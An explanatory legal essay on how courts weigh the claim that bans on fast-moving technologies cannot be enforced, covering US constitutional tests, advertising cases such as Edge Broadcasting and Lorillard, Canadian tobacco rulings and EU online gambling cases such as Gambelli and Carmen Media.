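# How courts weigh unenforceability when reviewing bans on fast-moving technologies

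## What does it mean to say a ban cannot be enforced, and when will a court listen?

Governments often ban a new technology, or limit who may sell or use it, while it is still spreading. People who lose out can ask a court to strike down the ban, and they often argue that it cannot work because users will get around it, the forbidden thing is already public, or the suppliers are abroad, beyond the reach of the police. Lawyers have made this argument against limits on advertising, online gambling, foreign websites, online pornography, exports of encryption software and the publication of secrets. They now also make it about artificial intelligence, because a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, fit in a file that people can copy.

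This section uses "enforceability objection" to mean the claim that a court should strike down or narrow a ban because nobody can make it work. Judges accept the objection in some cases and not in others. The outcome depends partly on which version the challenger argues, but more on the legal test the judge applies, because under some tests evidence that a law fails in practice hardly matters.

### Four forms of the objection

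- Evasion means that users or sellers get round a ban that remains in force. A fifteen-year-old who passes an online age check with an older brother's driving licence is evading it.
- Futility is the claim that a ban or court order achieves nothing because the material is already public. A newspaper could make this claim if a judge forbade it to print a memo that a hundred foreign websites had already posted.
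- Impossibility is the claim that the regulated person cannot do what the law requires. Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, pleaded that it had "no feasible way" to tell which visitors were hiding a Utah location behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that disguises where a user is, although Utah law made it liable for failing to check their ages.
- Displacement is the move of a banned activity to suppliers beyond the law's reach. A country that closes its own online casinos may find its gamblers betting with a company on a distant island.

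Challengers often treat evasion, futility, impossibility and displacement as one claim, but each requires different evidence. Someone who proves evasion has usually admitted that the ban stops some people, so the dispute is over how many. A challenger who claims futility makes no such admission. Impossibility has little to do with results, because a company may be unable to carry out a duty even if the public would gain a great deal from it. A challenger who proves displacement may be able to argue that the ban causes harm, because customers move from suppliers the state could supervise to suppliers it cannot.

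### Difficulty is not a ground by itself

Courts have no general rule that a law is void because it is hard to enforce. Police solve only a minority of burglaries, but no court has struck down a burglary law for that reason.

Difficulty in enforcing a ban can help the state defend a stricter one. Texas had long prohibited the distribution of sexually explicit material to children, but the prohibition worked poorly against websites, so in 2023 the legislature required many pornographic sites to check that visitors were adults. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), Justice Clarence Thomas treated the weakness of an age limit without age checks as a reason for the new duty. A seller with no obligation to check ages, he wrote, could escape liability by pleading ignorance. A legislature told that its ban is easy to evade may therefore respond with a stricter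 ban, and a court may accept that response.

A state that chooses not to enforce a law may still be able to enforce it. In late August 2026 Utah agreed to keep suspending enforcement of its age-check law against Aylo as long as Aylo kept blocking visitors from Utah. According to News From The States, the state's consumer protection division remained free to act against other sites. The agreement does not show that Utah was unable to enforce the law, and it did not settle whether the law was valid. A federal judge later blocked part of the law, as KSL reported in *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. American courts generally leave decisions about enforcement to the executive, and a law does not lapse because officials ignore it for years. Non-enforcement can make a challenge harder to bring, because a person who faces no real threat of prosecution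 may have no right to sue.

A challenger who wants a judge to consider that people can get around a ban therefore has to find a test under which effectiveness counts. The choice of test can decide the case. The challengers to the Texas law relied on the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. The websites and the ways around the law stayed the same as the case moved through three courts, but each court applied a different test. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, the appeals court applied rational-basis review and lifted the block, and the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and sided with Texas by six votes to three.

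### Rational basis

Rational basis is the minimum test that every US law must meet, and the only test for laws that touch no fundamental right. A law survives if a judge can conceive of facts, true or not, that would make it reasonable.

*FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) shows how little effectiveness matters. The U.S. Supreme Court was reviewing a rule about small satellite television systems. Congress required a local franchise for systems that linked separately owned buildings and exempted those that served buildings under common ownership. The Federal Communications Commission, the agency in charge, had told the lower court that it knew of no policy reason for the distinction beyond the ones a judge had suggested. The Supreme Court upheld it anyway. One defence was that common ownership was a rough sign of small size. The operators raised what amounts to an evasion argument, that a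 company could grow and still keep the exemption by putting a separate dish on each building. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, rejected this in one sentence because the cost of the extra dishes would itself limit growth.

The challenger bears the whole burden and has "to negative every conceivable basis which might support" the law, according to the *Beach* judgment, as quoted in the Institute for Justice's *The Rational Basis Test*. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but complained that review on these terms was "tantamount to no review at all," which is close to right for the objection that a law cannot be enforced.

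### Intermediate scrutiny

US judges use an intermediate test for laws that burden speech without targeting its message. One version comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card. Under that test, a law must further an important or substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and it may restrict speech no more than is essential to that interest. Later cases relaxed the last requirement, so the government now has to show that its interest "would be achieved less effectively absent the regulation" and that the law does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

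Under that wording, a ban that helps somewhat passes this part of the test even if some people evade it, because the judge compares it with having no law at all.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban on TikTok in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had forbidden companies to distribute or update the video app in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The government defended the law as a way to keep Americans' personal data from China. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because it had better ways to get the same information, and that Congress had left alone other apps that could collect as much data. The justices rejected both arguments, giving "substantial deference" to Congress's forecasts and repeating that a government need not deal with every part of a problem at once.

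Under intermediate scrutiny, the government formally carries the burden of justifying a law, but deference to Congress makes that burden lighter. In the TikTok case, Congress needed only to draw reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, and the Court faulted TikTok for giving no basis to think it had failed to do so. Gaps in a law's coverage still matter as evidence of motive. If a law singles out one speaker and the state can offer no persuasive reason, a judge may suspect that the stated aim is a pretext.

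The U.S. Supreme Court set out a separate test for restrictions on advertising in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). If an advertisement concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading, the state must have a substantial interest in restricting it, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Effectiveness is an express part of this test. A restriction fails if it gives "only ineffective or remote support" to the state's purpose.

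The case itself concerned New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. The state offered two reasons, and they fared differently. Its claim that the ban kept electricity prices fair failed because the link was too speculative. Its claim that the ban saved energy passed, even though oil dealers remained free to advertise and the regulator itself conceded that the savings would be piecemeal. The Court reasoned that the utility would not be fighting the ban unless advertising raised its sales. Any company that argues a ban is useless has to deal with this point, because its own lawsuit suggests that the ban bites. (How much outside advertising a ban can let in became the central dispute in *United States v. Edge Broadcasting*, a 1993 lottery case.)

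New York still lost because its ban also prohibited advertisements for efficient devices such as heat pumps, and the state had not shown that a narrower rule would be ineffective. The state bore the burden on both points.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes a suit by the AI company xAI against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test and refused to block the law, but thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. He declined to use the more lenient test for purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures, which need only be reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

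### Strict scrutiny

Laws that target speech because of its content face strict scrutiny. The government has to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means would serve it as well. Few laws survive this test, and Justice Thomas wrote in the Texas case that it achieves its purpose only if almost every law fails it.

Courts consider how well a ban works when they compare it with alternatives. In 2004 the Supreme Court left in place an order blocking the Child Online Protection Act, a federal law against posting material harmful to minors for commercial purposes. The government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would protect children less well than the law. The burden of proof was on the government, not the challengers, so doubt about whether filters worked as well counted against the government.

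### Pike balancing

US courts use a different test to protect trade between states, and it applies only to state and local laws. A law that treats local and outside firms alike stands unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* quotes this phrase from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona order that cantaloupes grown in the state also be packed there.

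In theory, a test that balances a law's benefits against its burdens suits the objection well, since a law that fails in practice has smaller benefits, but courts are less receptive in practice. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2023, pork producers challenged a California ban on selling meat from closely confined pigs and asked the justices to discount its benefits heavily. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered, in a part of his opinion that did not command a majority, that judges have no way to weigh money against moral and health interests. The producers had also conceded that a state may ban the sale of goods it considers immoral, and it is hard to show that evasion reduces a moral benefit of that kind.

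The challenger has the burden of proof. In another part of his opinion that lacked a majority, Gorsuch found that the producers had not even alleged facts that plausibly showed a substantial burden on interstate trade. A case that fails at this step ends before the court considers whether the law works.

### Agency rules and injunctions

When a US federal agency issues the ban, a challenger can also argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. The judge considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, whereas under rational basis review a judge may supply reasons the government never gave. A ban is therefore vulnerable if the agency received evidence that it would be easy to evade and never responded. The challenger bears the burden, and a win may be temporary because the agency can often reissue the rule with a fuller explanation. Some agency bans fail for reasons unrelated to whether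 they would work. In 2020, federal courts blocked the government's first attempt to restrict TikTok because it went beyond the emergency-powers statute the President had invoked.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Whoever asks for one has to justify it, and the judge has discretion to grant or refuse it after weighing the harm to each side and the public interest. Futility has its most direct effect here, because a judge can refuse to make an order that would protect nobody. A challenger who wants a law suspended before trial must also show a likelihood of winning, so the judge has to consider the test for the law itself as well. Appeals courts review the judge's decision with restraint. In the 2004 child-protection case, the justices asked whether the trial judge had abused that discretion, and they noted that the factual record was more than five years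 old.

### Proportionality

Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere mostly apply a single test to laws that limit rights. Once the challenger shows that a law interferes with a right, the state must show that the law pursues a legitimate aim, is suitable for achieving it, is necessary, and strikes a fair balance between its benefits and its harms.

Evasion of a ban can matter at several of these stages. The suitability stage is usually easy to pass, since a measure normally needs only to make some real contribution to its aim. At the necessity stage, the judge asks whether a milder measure would work equally well. A poor enforcement record hurts a ban most at the final balancing stage, because a small gain justifies only a small intrusion.

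### One leak under four tests

Suppose that, to reduce telephone fraud, a US state bans the supply of an app that clones a person's voice from a short recording. Of every 100 people who used the app, 30 stop and 70 continue with copies from abroad. Ten of the 100 were fraudsters, and they stop at the same rate as everyone else, so three stop and seven continue.

If a judge sees the ban as ordinary product regulation, rational basis review applies and the survey that produced these numbers is irrelevant. The ban stands because legislators could have supposed that fewer copies would mean fewer frauds, and it would stand even if it stopped only five.

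Now suppose the judge accepts that people also use the app for satire and storytelling, and that the ban incidentally burdens their speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, the ban does not fail just because 70 people keep using the app, since stopping three fraudsters still serves the state's goal. The state's problem is the 27 honest users who also stopped. Texas won partly because the U.S. Supreme Court saw no "substantial portion of the burden" that failed to serve the state's goals, but here nine-tenths of the burden falls on people who were never a danger. The outcome is uncertain, and it depends on who stops as well as how many. If all 30 were hobbyists and every fraudster kept a foreign copy, the same number of people would have stopped, but the ban would do nothing to reduce fraud.

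If the state had targeted what the cloned voices say, strict scrutiny would apply, and the ban would very likely fail because a milder rule can more easily match a ban that many people evade. The challenger might propose that the app require recorded consent from the person whose voice it copies. Since the ban stops only three fraudsters in ten, the state would have to prove that the consent rule could not stop that many.

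A *Pike* claim would come from an app maker in another state. Unlike the users, the maker can argue that it has lost all 100 customers while the state has got rid of three fraudsters. But it must first show a substantial burden on interstate trade as a whole, and its own lost sales may not be enough. It must then show that the burden is "clearly excessive", which is a demanding standard. The judge would have to compare lost revenue with avoided fraud, which some justices think courts should not do at all, so the state would probably keep its ban.

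## Do advertising bans fail when outside advertising still gets in?

Some advertising gets past a ban when a radio signal crosses a state line, a magazine arrives from another country with cigarette advertisements in it, or legislators exempt some advertisers. These gaps give American challengers a substantial argument, because the *Central Hudson* test requires the government to show that a restriction on advertising actually serves its purpose. In the cases so far, courts have given more weight to why advertising gets through than to how much gets through.

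### A station three miles from Virginia

Edge Broadcasting owned Power 94, an FM station licensed to serve Elizabeth City, North Carolina. The station broadcast from a site about three miles from the Virginia border. Virginians made up 92.2% of its listeners, and 95% of its advertising revenue came from Virginia.

Virginia ran a state lottery and promoted it vigorously. North Carolina had no state lottery, and its criminal law prohibited most lotteries and advertisements for them. Congress passed an exemption in 1975 that let a station advertise a state-run lottery only if the station was licensed in a state that had one. Edge, whose station was licensed in North Carolina, therefore had to refuse the Virginia lottery's paid advertisements, while stations licensed in Virginia broadcast lottery advertisements into North Carolina homes that Edge also reached.

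Two lower courts held that the law could not apply to Edge. The appeals court thought that North Carolinians within range were already "inundated" with Virginia's lottery advertising, so keeping lottery ads off one station did not shield them. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed it in 1993, by seven votes to two.

In the nine North Carolina counties that Edge reached, where 127,000 people lived, Edge accounted for 11% of radio listening. Stations that carried lottery advertisements accounted for 38%, and other stations that carried none accounted for 51%. Justice Byron White reasoned that letting Edge advertise the lottery would raise the share of listening on stations with lottery advertisements from 38% to 49%, and he would not treat that difference as insignificant. On his figures, the ban kept lottery advertisements off a little over a fifth of the radio listening they could otherwise have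 reached.

White's calculation depends on the baseline. The lower courts had compared North Carolina under the law with a North Carolina that heard no lottery advertisements, and by that standard the law failed. White compared it with what would happen if Edge advertised the lottery too, which favors the government as much as the comparison judges make under intermediate scrutiny.

White was less convincing about television. Virginia stations drew 75% of viewing in four of the nine counties and between 50% and 75% in three more. He answered that a great many people in the area very likely still saw little or no lottery advertising on television. That may be true, but judging by his own figures, the radio ban probably did little to reduce most households' exposure to lottery advertising.

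Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion, so the argument based on listening shares did not have majority support. The majority judged the restriction by its effect on the whole problem of neighbouring states with different lottery policies, rather than its effect at one station. On that view, the law would stand even if applying it to Edge achieved very little. Congress could reasonably expect every North Carolina station to have some North Carolina audience, and a general rule covering all of them would support the state's policy.

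The majority also defined the government's aim modestly. In its view, Congress wanted to support states without lotteries while leaving states with lotteries free to promote them, and this compromise meant that some lottery advertising would still reach North Carolinians. A challenger cannot easily prove that a law fails when its stated goal already allows for such gaps. This tempts governments to describe every gap as a compromise after the fact, and six years later the Court limited their ability to do so.

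White gave one more reason for rejecting Edge's argument, which was that it had "no logical stopping point." If Edge had won because Virginia's advertisements already reached its listeners, its own lottery advertisements would have reached communities further into North Carolina, and stations there could have made the same complaint about Edge. Each successful challenge would have supplied evidence for the next until little remained of the state's policy. This reasoning applies well beyond radio. It is a strong answer to anyone who uses existing evasion to win an exemption, because the exemption itself adds to the evasion.

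Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, dissented because he doubted that discouraging lottery play was important enough to justify suppressing truthful advertisements for an activity that was lawful in the neighboring state. Thirty-four states had lotteries by then, and North Carolina was considering one. His argument did not depend on the fact that outside advertising still got in.

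### Exemptions for the government's favourites

Stevens wrote the majority opinion in the next gambling case. Broadcasters around New Orleans wanted to advertise private casinos that were legal in Louisiana and neighbouring Mississippi, but the same 1934 federal statute prohibited it. The government argued that less advertising would mean less gambling and fewer of its social costs. It also argued that the ban would help states such as Texas and Arkansas, where private casinos were illegal and some Louisiana broadcasts could be heard.

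By then Congress had added large exemptions to the statute. A casino run by a Native American tribe under an agreement with its state could advertise on any station, including one broadcasting into a state with the strictest gambling laws. Casinos run by governments and non-profit organisations could advertise too. By the mid-1990s tribal casinos took in more than $3 billion a year, which was 18% of all casino gaming revenue and as much as all of Atlantic City. One official count found 60 tribes advertising their casinos on television and radio.

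In *Greater New Orleans Broadcasting Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ban could not apply to these broadcasters. Justice Stevens accepted that more advertising would probably have some effect on the demand for gambling, but reasoned that much of that advertising might only move gamblers from one casino to another. He added that Congress was also encouraging tribal casinos, and that their growth might well exceed any increase in gambling caused by private casinos' advertisements.

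The Federal Communications Commission, which enforced the ban, let broadcasters promise viewers "Vegas-style excitement" at an establishment with "casino" in its name, as long as the advertisement seemed to refer to the amenities and not to the gambling. Stevens did not blame the agency, which was trying to apply an awkward statute, but its practice further undermined the government's stated reasons for the ban.

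The justices refused to let the government return to the lower court with more evidence about advertising and compulsive gambling. The scheme was "so pierced by exemptions and inconsistencies" that evidence about the effects of advertising could not save it. When outsiders get round a ban, the government can defend it with figures, like those White used on radio listening. Here the problem was the exemptions in the statute itself, which no survey could change.

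The government also could not explain the exemptions by any difference in the gambling, since it admitted that tribal casinos offered the same games as private ones. It pointed out that tribal casinos were heavily regulated, but Stevens answered that if regulation made their social costs tolerable, Congress could have tried regulating private casinos before restricting their speech. His examples included betting limits, controls on gambling with credit and restrictions on cash machines inside casinos.

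### Who made the hole, and why

One rough way to reconcile the two gambling cases is that courts tolerate gaps in a ban when outsiders cause them, but not when the legislature creates them. Virginia stations were not trying to undermine North Carolina's policy, but their signals crossed the border. Congress itself created the casino exemptions.

But Congress also created the gap in the lottery advertising ban. It could have kept all lottery advertising off the air, as it had before 1975, or barred it on Virginia stations whose signals reached North Carolina. It chose neither. So a ban can survive a gap that the legislature knowingly left, and its survival seems to depend on whether the reason for the gap fits the ban's purpose.

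The lottery exemption followed state policy. A station could advertise a lottery only if its state had one, which matched the stated aim of respecting both kinds of state. The casino exemption depended on who owned the casino, which had no bearing on how much harm its customers might suffer. It also worked against the policies of the states it affected, because broadcasters in Louisiana could not advertise private casinos that were lawful there, while tribal casinos could advertise in places where private casinos were illegal. Stevens indicated that the result might have been different if the policy had been more coherent, or had allowed advertising by speakers in states that had legalised the activity.

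An exemption is usually better evidence for a challenger than a statistic on evasion, because the challenger can prove the exemption from the text of the law and the government has to justify it.

The advantage shrinks when a law restricts an activity rather than its advertising. Chief Justice William Rehnquist made this point in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's casino case. If Congress regulated the gambling industry itself, he thought, exemptions and inconsistencies like those that defeated the advertising ban "might well prove constitutionally tolerable", because a legislature may deal with a problem one step at a time.

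### The opposite mistake

Trying to leave no gaps in a ban, as the casino case may lead a legislature to do, can also go wrong, as it did in Massachusetts. In November 1998 the state joined more than 40 others in a settlement with the big cigarette companies. Its attorney general announced new regulations to "close holes" in the settlement, and his successor defended them. The regulations prohibited outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and, inside shops within the same distance, tobacco advertisements lower than five feet from the floor.

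In *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court's free speech ruling on advertising covered only smokeless tobacco and cigars, because a federal statute already prevented states from making their own rules on cigarette advertising. The tobacco companies argued that nobody had shown that restricting advertisements would reduce under-age use. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the Court, reviewed the evidence in some detail and disagreed.

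In one study, 72% of six-year-olds recognised Joe Camel, the cartoon character that promoted Camel cigarettes. After the character appeared, Camel's share of the youth market rose from 4% to 13%. Sellers of smokeless tobacco had increased their sales tenfold in the 1970s and 1980s by aiming at young men. Most of this evidence concerned the effects of advertising and did not directly test the effects of a ban, but the Court found it sufficient. O'Connor noted that governments may rely on studies and anecdotes from other places, and that the Court had accepted "simple common sense" in one case.

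The outdoor rule failed anyway, because it covered too much. The companies calculated that it would bar advertising in 87% to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. That figure appears to include the effect of ordinary zoning rules. The attorney general disputed it but conceded that the rule's reach was substantial. The rule also covered signs inside a shop that were visible from the street, advertisements of any size, and spoken statements. Adults could lawfully buy these products, and the state had not weighed what they and the sellers would lose.

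The five-foot rule failed for the simpler reason that it did not seem to protect children, since some are taller than five feet and the others can look up. This is one of the few places where the justices accepted something close to a pure enforceability objection, and they did so without any data because the weakness was plain from the rule's terms.

The Court struck down other restrictions but upheld the requirement that shops keep tobacco behind the counter so that customers must deal with a salesperson. That rule regulated how people got the product, left sellers free to communicate in other ways, and gave staff the chance to check a customer's age.

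Together, the casino and Massachusetts rulings leave regulators little room. A judge may find that a ban does not serve its purpose if it exempts too many advertisers, or that it restricts too much speech if it closes every gap.

### Imported magazines in Canada

Canada's Tobacco Products Control Act, in force from January 1989, banned nearly all advertising of tobacco sold in the country. Canadians read American magazines and watched American television, and the Act expressly allowed people to distribute imported publications and retransmit foreign broadcasts, whatever advertisements they contained. But it prohibited anyone in Canada from placing an advertisement in a foreign publication or broadcast if the main purpose was to sell tobacco in Canada.

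So the Act allowed advertisements that foreign companies had aimed at foreign readers, but it prohibited Canadian companies from sending their own advertisements out of the country and back in.

Two manufacturers, RJR-MacDonald and Imperial Tobacco, sued in Quebec. The government admitted on appeal that the ban limited freedom of expression, so the main question was whether the government could justify the limit under Canada's version of the proportionality test. Canadian judges call the suitability step "rational connection" and the necessity step "minimal impairment".

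The trial in *R.J.R. MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (A.G.)* lasted thirteen months, with 28 witnesses and some 560 exhibits (Cunningham, 1995). The trial judge found the link between advertising and smoking speculative and struck down the whole Act. The tobacco companies had argued that advertising only moves smokers between brands, much as Stevens later suspected that casino advertising moves gamblers between casinos. Cunningham, a former policy analyst at the Canadian Cancer Society who clearly sided with the government, replied that smokers can also quit, so advertising that keeps them smoking adds to total smoking.

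The Quebec Court of Appeal reversed the trial judge. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's account in *RJR-MacDonald Inc. v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1995), Judge LeBel, for the majority, conceded that no evidence proved on the balance of probabilities that the ban would cut smoking, but he thought it enough that a body of expert opinion supported the measure. At the minimal impairment step, he counted in the Act's favour that it did not control foreign advertising, that people could still smoke, and that they could still find product information in shops. He thus took the imported magazines, which a challenger would say made the ban pointless, as a sign that Parliament had shown restraint.

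Any government can make this argument under a proportionality test, and it has some force, since a ban that lets foreign magazines through restricts less speech than one that stops them at the border. But the argument helps only at the necessity step. At the suitability step, the same magazines are still a reason to doubt that the ban will do much.

The Supreme Court of Canada struck down the tobacco advertising provisions in 1995 because they failed the minimal impairment test. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. JTI MacDonald Corp* (2007), the Court explained that the government had failed to show that less intrusive measures were unavailable. The problem was the breadth of the domestic ban, and foreign magazines played no part in the explanation. The trial judge had already raised the issue of breadth, observing that nobody had produced evidence that a complete ban would reduce smoking more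 than a partial one.

Justice Gérard La Forest's 1995 dissent bears on disputes about whether a ban will work. He distinguished facts about who did what, which a trial judge is well placed to find, from predictions about how a law will change people's behaviour. He treated how an advertising ban would affect smoking as a prediction. On such questions, he argued, an appeals court owed little deference to the trial judge, and the government needed only a rational basis for its view. Under his approach, a challenger could lose the case even if the trial judge found its experts more persuasive.

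Parliament passed a replacement in 1997 that singled out particular kinds of advertising instead of banning nearly all of it. These included advertising that appeals to young people and "lifestyle" advertising, which associates a product with a way of living. Brossard, the dissenting judge in the Quebec Court of Appeal's earlier ruling, had said that a ban on lifestyle advertising alone could be justified because there was evidence that such advertising influenced the young.

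Three manufacturers challenged the 1997 law. The trial judge upheld it, but according to the Supreme Court of Canada, the Quebec Court of Appeal struck down parts of some provisions. CSP Daily News' *Supreme Smoke Ruling* reported that the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in 2007. The narrower ban had therefore passed the minimal impairment test, which the broader one had failed. Advertising in foreign magazines and broadcasts did not lead the courts to strike down either law.

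### When a leak justifies a wider ban

Legislators were extending bans to close gaps in them long before Texas required age checks. In 1876 Congress made it a crime to mail circulars about lotteries. Lotteries persisted, particularly the Louisiana Lottery, and newspapers could still carry their advertisements through the mail until Congress closed that loophole in 1890. The Louisiana Lottery then moved its operations to Honduras, and Congress responded in 1895 by outlawing the transport of lottery tickets in interstate and foreign commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the newspaper rule in 1892 and the transport rule in 1903.

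Tobacco is a better-documented example. After Congress banned cigarette advertising on radio and television, television advertising for small cigars "increased dramatically in 1972 and 1973" and their sales soared, according to a National Cancer Institute study that O'Connor quoted in the Massachusetts case. Congress extended the ban to small cigars in 1973.

This is useful evidence against partial bans, because sellers of a close substitute took over the airtime that the law had cleared. The cigarette ban may still have had some effect, since the figures concern cigars, and some people who would have started on cigarettes may not have smoked at all. The episode supports a ban that also covers the substitute.

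Advertising that crosses borders can also determine which government should act. When Quebec's appeals judges considered whether Canada's federal Parliament had the power to ban tobacco advertising, one question was whether the provinces could do the job themselves. Brossard, writing for all three judges on this point, held that they could not, since broadcasting and newspapers "do not recognize frontiers, still less provincial borders". Advertising could still enter from abroad under the federal ban, but that did not trouble him. He criticised the trial judge for considering effectiveness on this question, holding that it mattered to whether a limit on free expression was justified, not to which legislature had power over the subject.

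A government that justifies a wider advertising ban by pointing to gaps in existing restrictions should expect a judge to ask whether the new ban closely fits those gaps. The extension of the broadcast ban on cigarette advertising to small cigars fit closely. Massachusetts also set out to close gaps left by an earlier settlement, but its outdoor advertising rule covered most of three cities and restricted far more than the advertising that had attracted children. Evidence of the gaps helped the state establish that advertising mattered, but it still had to show why a narrower rule would not have been enough.

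## Why have bans on online gambling survived in court?

A bookmaker in Gibraltar can take bets from someone in Lisbon without employing anyone in Portugal. Foreign gambling companies therefore have good reason to argue that national bans cannot work, but judges have mostly rejected the argument. Judges have instead objected to several national gambling laws because the government was encouraging people to gamble while trying to protect them from gambling.

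In the leading European cases, national judges asked the European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, what EU law allowed. The Court interprets the law, and the national judge then decides the case. The EU treaties let a company based in one member state sell its services in the others, so a country that shuts out a foreign bookmaker must justify the restriction. The Court applies a form of proportionality and also requires it to treat foreign and domestic firms alike.

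### Italy wanted more betting

According to the European Court of Justice's press release *Laws which reserve the collection of bets to the State* (2003), Piergiorgio Gambelli and 137 other people ran centres in Italy that collected sports bets and sent them over the internet to an English bookmaker, Stanley International Betting. Italian law reserved this business for the state and its licensees, and prosecutors brought criminal charges against the group. The Italian government confirmed at the hearing that anyone who bet online from home with a foreign bookmaker, paying by credit card, was also committing an offence.

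In *Gambelli* (2003) the European Court of Justice accepted that a state may restrict gambling to protect consumers, prevent fraud and stop people squandering their money. It also accepted that moral, religious and cultural factors give governments some freedom to decide how much protection their citizens need. But it required the restrictions to limit betting "in a consistent and systematic manner", a condition that later cases have repeated.

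Italy had trouble meeting that condition because the Italian judge had found that the state was greatly expanding betting to raise money. The Court replied that authorities who encourage people to gamble in order to raise public revenue cannot then rely on a need to reduce gambling. Portugal had warned that in an open market money would flow from small countries to large ones with bigger prizes, and that the small countries would have to raise taxes. The Court dismissed that kind of argument in one sentence, saying that a government cannot defend a restriction by pointing to the tax it would otherwise lose.

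The Court left the final decision to the Italian judge but asked some pointed questions. One was whether it was excessive to punish people for betting from home when licensed Italian bodies were encouraging betting. Another was whether prison terms of up to a year for intermediaries went further than fighting fraud required, given that the bookmaker already faced controls and penalties in its own country.

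### A football league and its sponsor

Portugal gave the exclusive right to run lotteries and football betting to Santa Casa da Misericórdia de Lisboa, a charitable body that the state closely controls. A 2003 decree extended that monopoly to the internet. Bwin, an online bookmaker based in Gibraltar, had no office in Portugal but sponsored the country's professional football league, which renamed its top division after the company. Santa Casa's gaming department fined the league €75,000 and Bwin €74,500.

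Portugal won in the European Court of Justice's *Liga Portuguesa de Futebol Profissional and Bwin International Ltd* (2009). The government said its main aim was to protect gamblers from fraud by operators, which the Court accepted as legitimate. The Court reasoned that the restriction was suitable because giving one operator the exclusive right to offer online gambling, under strict public control, could keep gambling "within controlled channels".

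On whether the ban was necessary, Portugal argued that it lacked the means of control over a company based abroad that it had over Santa Casa. Bwin replied that it already answered to regulators in its home country. The Court sided with Portugal, because the EU had no common rules for online gambling and the home regulator might struggle to judge an operator's honesty. It added that customers never meet an online operator in person, which makes fraud easier, and that a bookmaker sponsoring teams might be able to influence the matches it takes bets on.

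A challenger would say that Portugal's ban could not work because the bookmaker, Bwin, was in Gibraltar, far from Portuguese officials. Portugal gave that distance as its reason for having the ban. This is persuasive as an argument about fraud, since a state cannot easily inspect the books of a company based elsewhere. But it explains only why Portugal did not want its citizens to use Bwin. It does not show that the ban stopped them, and the Court did not ask how many went on betting there.

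The league also mattered for enforcement because Portuguese officials could take action against an association of Portuguese football clubs, regardless of what they could collect from Bwin in Gibraltar. Bwin's logos were on the players' shirts and around the stadiums.

### The objection gets a direct answer

On 8 September 2010 the Court decided two sets of German cases. One concerned Carmen Media, another Gibraltar company, whose licence covered only bets from abroad. In 2006 it asked the German state of Schleswig-Holstein to declare that it could lawfully offer sports betting there online, and the state refused. By the time the case reached the Court, a treaty among the German states banned offering public gambling online. The German judge doubted that such a ban was a suitable way to protect minors and fight addiction.

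In *Carmen Media* (2010) the European Court of Justice held that a ban on online gambling could be suitable for achieving its aims even though the same games stayed legal in shops. The Court reasoned that online games are easy to reach at any hour and that people can play them often and for large sums, anonymously and with nobody around to notice a problem. It also accepted a one-year transition for businesses that had sold lotteries only online, because the period was short and allowed them to move to other channels.

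The ruling is narrow because the German judge had described the doubts only in general terms, so the Court considered only whether an internet ban was suitable "in principle". The difficulty of policing foreign websites came up in the other set of cases, *Stoß*, where a judge in Stuttgart had asked whether a state monopoly on sports betting was unsuitable because foreign companies would keep taking bets from Germans through the internet.

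The European Court of Justice held that the difficulty of enforcing the monopoly online could not, "as such", make it unlawful. It conceded that illegal online transactions may be harder to control, especially across borders, but noted that this problem extends well beyond gambling. The Court said a state does not lose the right to apply its rules to the internet "simply because that technological medium has a character that is in essence transnational". It added that member states had legal means of enforcing their rules, as effectively as possible, against internet companies within their jurisdiction.

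The Court's first reason is stronger, since the same objection would defeat bans on selling counterfeit medicines online. The point about legal means is less convincing, because the companies that cause most of the trouble are the ones a state struggles to bring within its jurisdiction.

The words "as such" leave some room for a challenger to argue that a ban did not limit gambling at all because nearly everyone ignored it. That would take evidence, and the Stuttgart judge had described the problem only as "certain difficulties". The Court did not require a state to commission a study before adopting its restriction, but it expected the government to bring evidence to court that the restriction was proportionate.

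Challenging individual enforcement orders does little to help opponents of a ban. In *Ladbrokes v Sporttotalisator* (2010), the CJEU considered orders enforcing Dutch gambling law against a British bookmaker. It held that once the underlying law complies with EU rules, national judges need not check whether each enforcement order is suitable and proportionate, as long as the order is necessary to make the law effective and adds no restriction of its own.

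### How the German monopoly went wrong

Germany defended its monopoly on sports betting as a way to fight addiction. Meanwhile, the number of licensed casinos rose from 66 in 2000 to 81 in 2006. The federal government also loosened the rules on gambling machines, which the German judge in *Carmen Media* described as the most addictive games of all. Cafés could have three machines instead of two, and arcades could have twelve instead of ten. The shortest permitted game fell from twelve seconds to five, and the maximum loss rose from €60 to €80.

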